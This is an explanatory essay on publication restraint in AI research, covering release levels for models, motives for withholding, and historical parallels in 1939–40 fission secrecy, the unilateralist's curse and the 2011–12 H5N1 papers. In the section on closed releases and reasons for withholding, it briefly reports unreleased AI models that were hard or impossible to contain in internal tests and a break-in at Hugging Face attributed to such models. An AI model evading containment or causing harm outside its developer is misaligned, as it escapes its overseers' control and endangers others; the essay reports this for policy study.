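# Publication Restraint in AI Research and How Laboratories Settle Disagreement about a Model's Implications

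## What publication restraint is and what can be withheld

Publication restraint means withholding a model, method or finding, delaying its release, or limiting who may use it, because of its expected effects on the world. For example, a research group might leave the code out of a paper on voice cloning, or a company might let only its own staff run a language model it has trained. Both depart from usual practice in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Researchers in the field usually publish their papers, often their code, and in many cases the trained model.

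AI researchers have practical reasons to publish their work openly. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, traced the habit to the aims of spreading the benefits of research across society and letting other researchers criticise a result and build on it. Researchers also want credit, and a group that waits may lose its claim to have been first. But open publication never meant full disclosure. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed out that few laboratories always published a system that others could run, and that many papers lacked the detail needed for a straightforward replication.

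For a decade, large technology firms hired academics away from universities by offering higher pay and letting them go on publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, leading firms began asking employees to keep their advances secret. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, has since counted the papers and preprints led by 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never led one, according to Celina Zhao's news report, reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work, but the largest developers have come to disclose less there too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of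 several of their biggest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index.

Much of this nondisclosure looks like ordinary trade secrecy. It counts as publication restraint only when someone withholds something because of the effects its release would have.

### The parts of a release

A developer can release some parts of an AI system and withhold others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these parts into three overlapping groups: the model itself, material that helps outsiders analyse its risks, and material that helps them build a copy.

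A developer can withhold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. With the training code and the method (the technical paper, the settings, and the tricks that made training work), a competent group with enough computing power can make something similar. Outsiders can search the training data for private or biased material, or train on it themselves. Test results show what the model can do and where it fails. A developer can also withhold the fact that the model exists.

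Leaving details out of a publication rarely makes the work impossible to copy, but it does make copying harder. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the skill needed to reproduce an achievement falls as more is published. Someone with only a vague description needs great skill, someone with pseudocode needs less, and someone with source code, a trained model and a tutorial needs very little. This is as true for graduate students as for criminals, so every omission that hinders misuse also slows legitimate research.

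Test results and the model's existence don't fit this picture well, because neither is a component that anyone could run. The reason to withhold them is what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an attention hazard, meaning that a publication may alert people to a harmful use they hadn't thought of. Their example is the idea of using a cloned voice for phone fraud. Silence can also do harm, because telephone companies may do nothing about faked caller numbers until the public starts to worry about cloned voices.

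### Degrees of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, placed the ways of releasing a system on a gradient with six levels. Her examples below show how each developer first released its system.

| Level | Who can run the model | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's staff, or only some of them | Gopher (DeepMind) | Nothing has left the building |
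| Gradual or staged | A widening circle, with time between steps to look for harm | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | It can halt later stages |
| Hosted | Users of a web page or app that the developer runs | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Customers whose own programs send requests to the developer's servers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Downloadable | Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware | OPT-175B (Meta) | No |
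| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data, code and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |

At the hosted, cloud and downloadable levels, the developer also chooses whether to admit everyone or only people it has approved. Under restricted access, the developer hosts the model and lets only selected users run it, subject to conditions. Approval works less well for downloads, because researchers pass files to one another. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them twelve days after the service opened.

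A model's place on the gradient does not determine how many people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000. A chat page requires no such hardware from its users, so an amateur with bad intentions may get more out of a closed model with a free web page, while a well-funded group gains more from downloaded weights, which it can retrain unmonitored.

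The closed end of the gradient has also become more complicated since Solaiman based it on systems from 2018 to 2022. A company may now use an unreleased model, and that model can cause harm outside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes a break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities infrastructure for notifying outside authorities when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold.

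### Reversible and irreversible choices

A developer can reverse a decision to keep a model closed, but it cannot undo the release of a model's weights once other people have copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can neither recall the model nor rely on its safeguards. A developer also cannot withdraw a method once people have read about it in a paper.

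Hosted access falls in between. The developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off, but it cannot retrieve answers already given. Brundage and colleagues warned that an attacker who can only send queries may still reconstruct the underlying model from the replies.

Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "access ratchet" for the process by which malicious users gain a capability. They must first learn that it exists, then turn it into something they can use, and then find that it is worth using. Each step is hard to undo, so it is easier to intervene early. Several of the timetables they list keep the publication decision open for a while. A laboratory can set a release date that leaves time for defences, review the question every two months, or wait for an outside event such as another group publishing the same result.

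A developer can correct a mistaken delay but not a mistaken release, which seems to favour waiting. But delay deprives people who would have used the model well, and its benefit may be small. That benefit depends on the lead time, meaning how long it takes someone else to reproduce a withheld result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That figure comes from a combined index of many tests, so a particular dangerous skill could take much longer to spread, or less time. Whether a few months help depends on whether defenders use them. Coordinated disclosure in computer security is based on the hope that they will. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and publishes after a set delay.

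### Reasons for withholding

When developers publicly explain why they withheld a model, they most often say that somebody might misuse it for fraud, hacking or weapons. They may also fear accidents, in which the model does damage that no user intended. The people Mills interviewed described unreleased systems that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

A laboratory may withhold research to protect its competitive position, even if it sees no harm in publishing. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas quoted in Zhao's report, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where patents protect a published discovery. AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing their discoveries. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented parts of it, but the ethicist Mohamed Abdalla doubts that anybody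 pays Google for it.

Laboratories may also have legal reasons to withhold material, especially training data, which may contain copyrighted work or personal details that nobody consented to share. Reputation can be another motive. A company may hide a model that produces embarrassing output, and it may also profit from a rumour that it has built something too powerful to release. In September 2026, the investor Michael Burry accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI to build hype ahead of possible stock-market listings, according to IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026).

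Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart, mainly because they all lead to the same act. A company might keep its weights private and sell access through its own servers because it fears misuse, or because doing so is good for sales. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons for withholding the same training details. The company also holds the test results, which are usually the best evidence for a claim of danger. A company, or even a single executive, can also have several of these motives at once.

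The kind of information a developer withholds sometimes suggests its motive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) scores thirteen developers on what they disclose, and ten of them published none of the key information about environmental impact, such as energy and water use. That information would probably be of little use to criminals, so competition or reputation is the likelier reason for withholding it. Brundage and colleagues had already warned that fear of misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for secrecy whose real motive is commercial. They asked anyone who restricts publication to give the reasons publicly, which helps only to the extent that outsiders can check them.

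### Three disagreements

People who disagree about whether to release a model are often disagreeing about different things. They may disagree about what the model can do. For example, one tester sees it break into a practice network and concludes that it could rob a bank, while a colleague expects a defended network to stop it. They may agree on what it can do but disagree about what others would do with it. If a model can clone any voice, fraudsters might start using it, or they might continue with the telephone scams that already make them money. Or they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two directors might both accept an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm, but only one of them would release the model.

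Further testing can narrow a dispute about what a model can do, but forecasts of how other people will act are harder to check, even in hindsight. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, had existed for three years when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. That could mean the worry about it was overblown, but it could equally mean that restraint had worked, because the researchers behind Face2Face had chosen not to share their code. No experiment will settle how much risk is acceptable, so someone with authority eventually has to decide.

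Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most apparent clashes of values over openness stem from disagreements about more specific questions, such as whether restriction works when a rival may soon release the same thing, and whether misuse is a greater danger than leaving control of AI to a few wealthy groups. In practice, differences in beliefs and values are hard to separate. Mills reports that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI think the problem of controlling the strongest models is fixable, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new ones. The wish to stop could come from a more pessimistic forecast, a lower tolerance for risk, or both.

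### Who decides

The researcher who produced a result knows it best and has the most to gain from publishing it. A reviewer, who may be a colleague, an internal committee or a journal's referee, looks for harms the researcher missed or played down. In a company, an executive then makes the decision, and must also consider customers and rivals. The board of directors can usually overrule or replace the executive. Outside evaluators test a model on terms the developer has agreed to, and generally cannot block its release. A government can forbid publication or compel disclosure, but only if it knows there is something to ask about. Solaiman doubted that developers should settle such questions alone because, although they understand their systems better than anyone, one organisation rarely employs all the kinds of expert needed to foresee the effects, and no standards body existed to fill the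 gap.

The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues was an early call for a formal step before AI research is published. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford, and its twenty-six authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now chief executive of Anthropic. They asked whether some AI research, beginning with work on digital security, should undergo "pre-publication risk assessment", which would mean analysing what would happen if a capability became widely available and using that analysis to decide whether to publish it and how fully. They raised this as a question for study and acknowledged that it might be premature. They also expected limits on the spread of code to fail against well-resourced groups, which could steal it, but to work better against less capable ones.

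One of the report's suggestions was that a coordinating institution could hold a paper back until safeguards were ready but record who had made the discovery first, so that the author would still get credit. The report also recommended learning from biologists and computer-security researchers, who already had some practice at reviewing work for danger before publication. It left open how AI researchers would come to adopt such a system without a law requiring it.

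## How nuclear physicists tried to keep fission results secret, 1939–1940

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish certain measurements. A laboratory in Paris declined, and the arrangement collapsed. A more formal one followed in 1940. Although no law required it, the editors of American physics journals began sending uranium papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee of scientists, which told them what to hold back. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs both attempts from letters, cables and interviews.

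### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Around the start of 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle found in most nuclei, strikes it. Each splitting, or fission, releases a great deal of energy for a single atom, but far too little to run a machine or cause an explosion. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, which could go on to split other nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Edward Teller later explained in an interview for Web of Stories how quickly those neutrons could multiply. If one neutron goes in and two come out, the next steps produce four, eight and sixteen. After ten steps there are about a thousand, and after twenty about a million.

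The exact number of neutrons released per fission matters because many of them never split another nucleus. Some escape from the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus. Physicists at Columbia University in New York first estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. A Paris group soon estimated between three and four. The true value is about 2.5, according to Weart.

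The same number mattered for both power stations and bombs, which makes this an early case of dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm.

### Fermi and Szilard at Columbia

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty so that it would stay secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and found the idea of secrecy in science alien.

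When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted to reach Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia from Fascist Italy, because he thought they were the most likely to look for neutrons released by fission. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled asking Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the matter ought to be kept secret. Rabi reported back that Fermi had said "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

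Nobody in this exchange disputed the ten per cent. As Szilard saw it, both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. They disagreed mainly about how to act on a small chance of something terrible, so a better estimate might not have led them to agree. Fermi also objected to secrecy for a reason that did not depend on the odds, which was that he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality.

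By mid-March the Columbia physicists had seen the neutrons in two experiments. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Teller met Fermi and urged him to keep the results secret. Fermi argued for publishing, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the wish of the majority. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

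Fermi and Szilard then learned that Joliot's group had published a note in *Nature* reporting that fission releases neutrons. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, because they would know his results without sharing their own. They could not agree, so they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who decided after some weeks to publish.

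Szilard thought Pegram had based his decision on a false premise. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber about them, under a pledge of secrecy. In explaining Pegram's decision, Weart gives more weight to the refusal that had by then arrived from Paris.

The "Nuts!" remark, the ten per cent figure and the promise to follow the majority all come from Szilard's recollections in interviews taped around 1960, some twenty years later. His widow and a co-editor transcribed the tapes. Letters from the time support the general picture. Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 to raise the question of secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. Yet *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official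 American history of the bomb project, lists Fermi among the foreign-born physicists behind the early efforts to restrict publication. Smyth may have had Fermi's later cooperation in mind, or may have grouped him with the others.

### The Paris group publishes

In his February letter, Szilard warned Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, waited some weeks but received no cable. Kowarski later recalled that they assumed the idea had been dropped, so they published.

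The formal proposal reached Halban and his colleagues only at the end of March, in a cable from his friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist. It called for physicists to keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had been first but delay printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, then visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results from military experts, but agreed to go along. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

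The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that an American news service had reported on 24 February that uranium gave off neutrons. Szilard replied that the report concerned the few neutrons that appear seconds after fission, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Joliot answered that he favored publishing now.

Weart found other reasons besides the misunderstanding over the news report. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. His group thought bombs were many years away, if they were possible at all, and that industrial power would come first. They needed money to develop it and expected trouble raising funds if somebody else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two Central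 European refugees supported. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Even if every laboratory kept its word, they did not believe privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

The French physicists were wrong to believe that scientists everywhere were working on the same problem. When the French team first detected the neutrons, only Columbia was running a similar experiment. Silence in Paris and New York might therefore have gained some lead time, but probably not much, because others could repeat the work, as outsiders did in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had withheld.

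The French estimate of three to four neutrons, which *Nature* printed on 22 April, persuaded many physicists that a uranium chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart judges that Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success", which seems generous. The subject was already in the newspapers. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that on 30 April the *New York Times* ran a report of a physics meeting under the headline "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast".

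### Breit's committee

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the neutral United States kept publishing much as before. President Roosevelt had appointed a committee on uranium, but it did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

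Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked for a delay. A surviving letter from the journal, dated 14 February, confirms that it would hold the manuscript until he released it (The Physical Review, 1940). He also told the government through Albert Einstein that he would publish the paper unless somebody took an interest. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

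Persuading scientists to withhold papers did not keep all dangerous work out of print. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted. They had not seen its connection with fission and did not know their work was dangerous, so a request to withhold dangerous work could not have stopped them. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

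By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method, which was to have sensitive papers reviewed before publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and proposed the review through his seat on one of its committees. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates Breit's solution to about the beginning of June. The Academy" set up a committee covering every field of military interest, and Breit headed its subcommittee on uranium. When an editor had doubts about a paper, he sent a copy to Breit, who usually mailed it to the other members and then told the editor their decision. They approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

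Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Brundage and colleagues suggested a similar way to protect credit in AI almost eighty years later. Szilard had wanted to go further and pay young physicists extra, because those who had not yet established a reputation gave up the most by not publishing.

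In *Gregory Breit* (1975), a telephone interview for the American Institute of Physics, Breit remembered naming the subcommittee after isotopes (variants of an element) to avoid mentioning uranium. Szilard had pushed hardest for secrecy but was kept out of the group that ran it, which Breit attributed to some prejudice against him.

The arrangement had several advantages over the pact of 1939. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and a national academy supported the request. The committee did not need cooperation from the French, who had stopped publishing. German troops were overrunning France as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

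Smyth called the system very successful and stressed that it was voluntary. But he noted that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, which cut the number of doubtful papers almost to nothing, so the committee was only partly responsible for the silence that followed. Its promise to authors was kept at least in part. Two papers reporting the discovery of plutonium, submitted in early 1941, were published after the war (APS News, 2024).

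### Did the secrecy change anything?

The best-known claim that secrecy mattered concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very low. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and recalled that Fermi lost his temper. Pegram then asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption in January 1941, and the German programme turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

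In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the measurements from the wartime reports. Physicists express neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower figure is better for a moderator. The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Fermi's 1940 figure was 3.0, which Park and colleagues think was too low for the commercial graphite he was using because of flaws in the design of his experiment. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe got 7.5. He had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, as the Americans had, and his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

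Boron was the larger obstacle. Bothe's graphite held the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with Park and colleagues' corrected figures of roughly 1.4 to 3.4 for the American samples. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. German manufacturers had lost their imports of American coke in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke that was available. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample contained some boron, but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon in Germany.

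Publishing Fermi's number might have led German physicists to look for boron sooner, but it would not have given them better coke. Werner Heisenberg had also already predicted a value of 3.0. The claim that secrecy kept Germany from a graphite reactor therefore looks weak. Weart's suggestion that the figure might also have redirected Soviet and British work is harder to test, and in the British case secrecy would have withheld the figure from a future ally.

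The second claim is that the lack of publications exposed the secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched the journals for work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He wrote to Stalin that the other powers must be building a bomb and that the Soviet Union should start its own project. According to the Nuclear Museum, he also wrote that year to Igor Kurchatov, who later directed the Soviet programme.

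More than a year before Flerov urged a programme, Maslov (1941) pressed for military work on atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's greater interest to spies' reports of the British and American efforts, which began arriving soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. An archive summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports for the small programme that Stalin began around the end of 1942. Flerov's inference was sound, but it probably added little to what the spies had reported.

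### The unilateralist's curse

In spring 1939 a single group could end the secrecy for everyone by publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered several actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step alone, such as publishing a result, but have only imperfect estimates of whether it would do good or harm. If each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic actor decides for the rest. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits.

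Suppose that publishing a result would do harm, and that each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five groups and a 20% chance of error each, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the groups vote and abide by the majority, at least three of the five must be wrong for the result to be published, and the chance falls to 5.8%.

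A rule requiring unanimous consent would almost eliminate this error but invite the opposite one, because any single group could then block a publication that would do good. If groups are equally likely to err in that direction, the figures are these:

| Rule for five groups | Harmful result gets published | Beneficial result gets suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| Majority decides | 5.8% | 5.8% |
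| All must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If all five rely on the same belief, they are right or wrong together, and the chance of error is 20% under every rule. The physicists of 1939 were closer to this case. Fermi, Bohr and the French all doubted that a bomb was near, and they pictured one as tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, and plutonium had not been discovered. A vote among them would mostly have counted the same oversight several times. The calculation also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but Joliot's group had its funding and its claim to priority to think about.

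Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their evidence, although sharing it may be the very thing in dispute. They can also correct their own estimates. If one person's decision to publish makes the difference, all of that person's peers must have decided against publishing, and the person should treat this as evidence that they were too optimistic. Or they can keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a vote or an established institution, a policy Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Fermi did this twice, first when he accepted the majority's decision and again when he withheld the carbon figure.

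Someone must also decide who may vote. Fermi agreed to abide by the majority at a meeting with Szilard and Teller, where the majority favoured secrecy. Back at Columbia, Rabi told Szilard that everyone else in the group opposed secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether only those able to act should vote, or also the people the decision would affect.

Deferring to others does harm when the others are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that universal deference might not have improved history overall, but they answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that past societies may have suppressed so much independent action that the unilateralist's curse, which makes such action too common, partly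 offset the suppression.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further, arguing that dissenters already face lawsuits, lost funding and the pull of loyalty, so a general rule of conformity would add to a pressure that is often too strong. One reader commented that a majority whose members all take their opinions from the same authority should count for little more than one vote. Deference can make this independence problem worse if people stop forming their own views before they vote.

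Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often handle the problem. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the danger. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, lightly regulated areas and small chances of very large harm. Fission in 1939 met all of these conditions, and there was no later stage of review to keep Joliot's results from the readers of *Nature*.

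## How a review board reversed itself on two influenza papers, 2011–2012

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread disease. The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where researchers agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, soon issued guidelines on the same principle. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them, after nearly fifty years, with a policy covering all biological hazards. The biologists of the 1970s restricted experiments rather than publication, hoping to settle the safety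 questions before anyone had a dangerous result to publish.

In 2011 two groups of influenza researchers already had such results, and the US government asked a board of outside experts what journals should print from their papers. The board unanimously advised leaving out the methods. About three months later it advised publishing both papers, though a third of its voting members objected to publishing one of them.

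### The first recommendation

The H5N1 influenza virus lives mainly in birds. It rarely infects people or spreads between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread through the air among mammals. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin led separate NIH-funded studies of the question. Both teams used ferrets, whose influenza resembles the human disease in some respects, and produced viruses that spread between the animals through the air. The results suggested that such a virus might also evolve in nature, but each paper described how to make one.

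Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. That autumn the government referred both to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December NIH announced that the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the methods or other details that would let someone repeat the work. The health department agreed and sent the board's recommendation to the authors and editors as non-binding advice.

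In an article in *Science* in January 2012, the board's members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. To assess the risk, they wrote, they had to judge the intentions and abilities of people who might want to do harm, and how well prepared the public was. They could not measure any of this precisely, but they thought the possible harm unusually large and appealed to a duty "to do no harm". Szilard had reasoned in much the same way in 1939, when he wanted physicists to take precautions against a chain reaction that might never work. The board's members also thought most of the research's benefit could be kept, because governments could learn from the conclusion alone that they needed to prepare, and health officials who needed the details could get them through a secure system that the government was trying to set up.

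On 20 January the authors and other H5N1 researchers announced that for 60 days they would stop experiments that made the virus more transmissible in mammals and stop working with the viruses they had already made. The two journals separately held back the papers. The researchers' pause lasted about a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Why selective sharing failed

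The board's compromise depended on getting the full papers to the intended readers and nobody else. Breit's committee had similarly sent withheld uranium papers to a limited number of researchers in 1940. The intended readers in 2012 were much harder to list because they included health laboratories in the countries where H5N1 was circulating.

Those countries also had a claim on the results. In May 2011, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous influenza viruses and the recipients share the benefits of studying them. Both teams had received their samples through WHO's network, although before the framework existed. If an American committee kept the findings from the countries that had supplied the viruses, they might be less willing to supply more. WHO warned on 30 December that the research must not undermine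 the framework.

On 16 and 17 February, WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of affected countries. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security, but could not work out who would decide on access, how to send the details safely, or how recipients would keep them confidential. They also doubted that redaction would hide much, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could probably infer what was missing. The group concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and, from a public health perspective, preferred full publication. But it wanted the journals to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the work to the public.

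If experts can guess the redacted details, redaction gives little protection. But full publication is also less urgent, because a skilled health laboratory could have guessed the same details.

Export law made selective sharing harder still. Many countries require a licence to send certain sensitive technical information abroad. American rules exempt openly published information, so sharing details cut from a paper could have required a licence, even though publishing the full paper would not. But in April 2012 Fouchier said that Dutch export law barred him from publishing his work or even talking about it publicly, according to a news story reposted by Pandemic Information News (2012).

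### The second vote

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors, and heard from influenza researchers, health officials and journal editors. They also received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was spreading. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

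NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought that nobody could soon use Fouchier's paper to do harm, because the mutations it described did not appear to yield a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters concluded from the same manuscript that the modified viruses did spread this way and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They called the information "immediately and directly enabling". They still voted for Kawaoka's paper, which described work with less virulent strains, so they did not oppose publishing this kind of research in general.

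This disagreement was about what the experiment had found. The board's members had written in their January article that one team's virus was still highly pathogenic, so the majority seems to have changed its mind after hearing the authors' clarifications. But the participants in Geneva had noted that neither team designed its study to measure how harmful the new viruses were or how well they spread, so there was little evidence on the point that divided the board.

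The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority had concluded from new data on the virus's evolution in the field that knowing the mutations could help health officials spot dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was not equipped to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The majority also worried that other countries would accuse the United States of hiding useful health information.

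The board's options had also changed. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had in effect ruled out redaction before the meeting. That left full publication or none. A member who preferred redaction to full publication, and full publication to none, would have voted to withhold the methods in 2011 and to publish them in March 2012 without coming to think the paper any safer. The majority's stated reasons suggest that at least some members did change their view of the danger, but the vote alone can't show how many.

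All the members agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with selected readers. The majority expected other results to appear very soon that would be too dangerous to publish widely.

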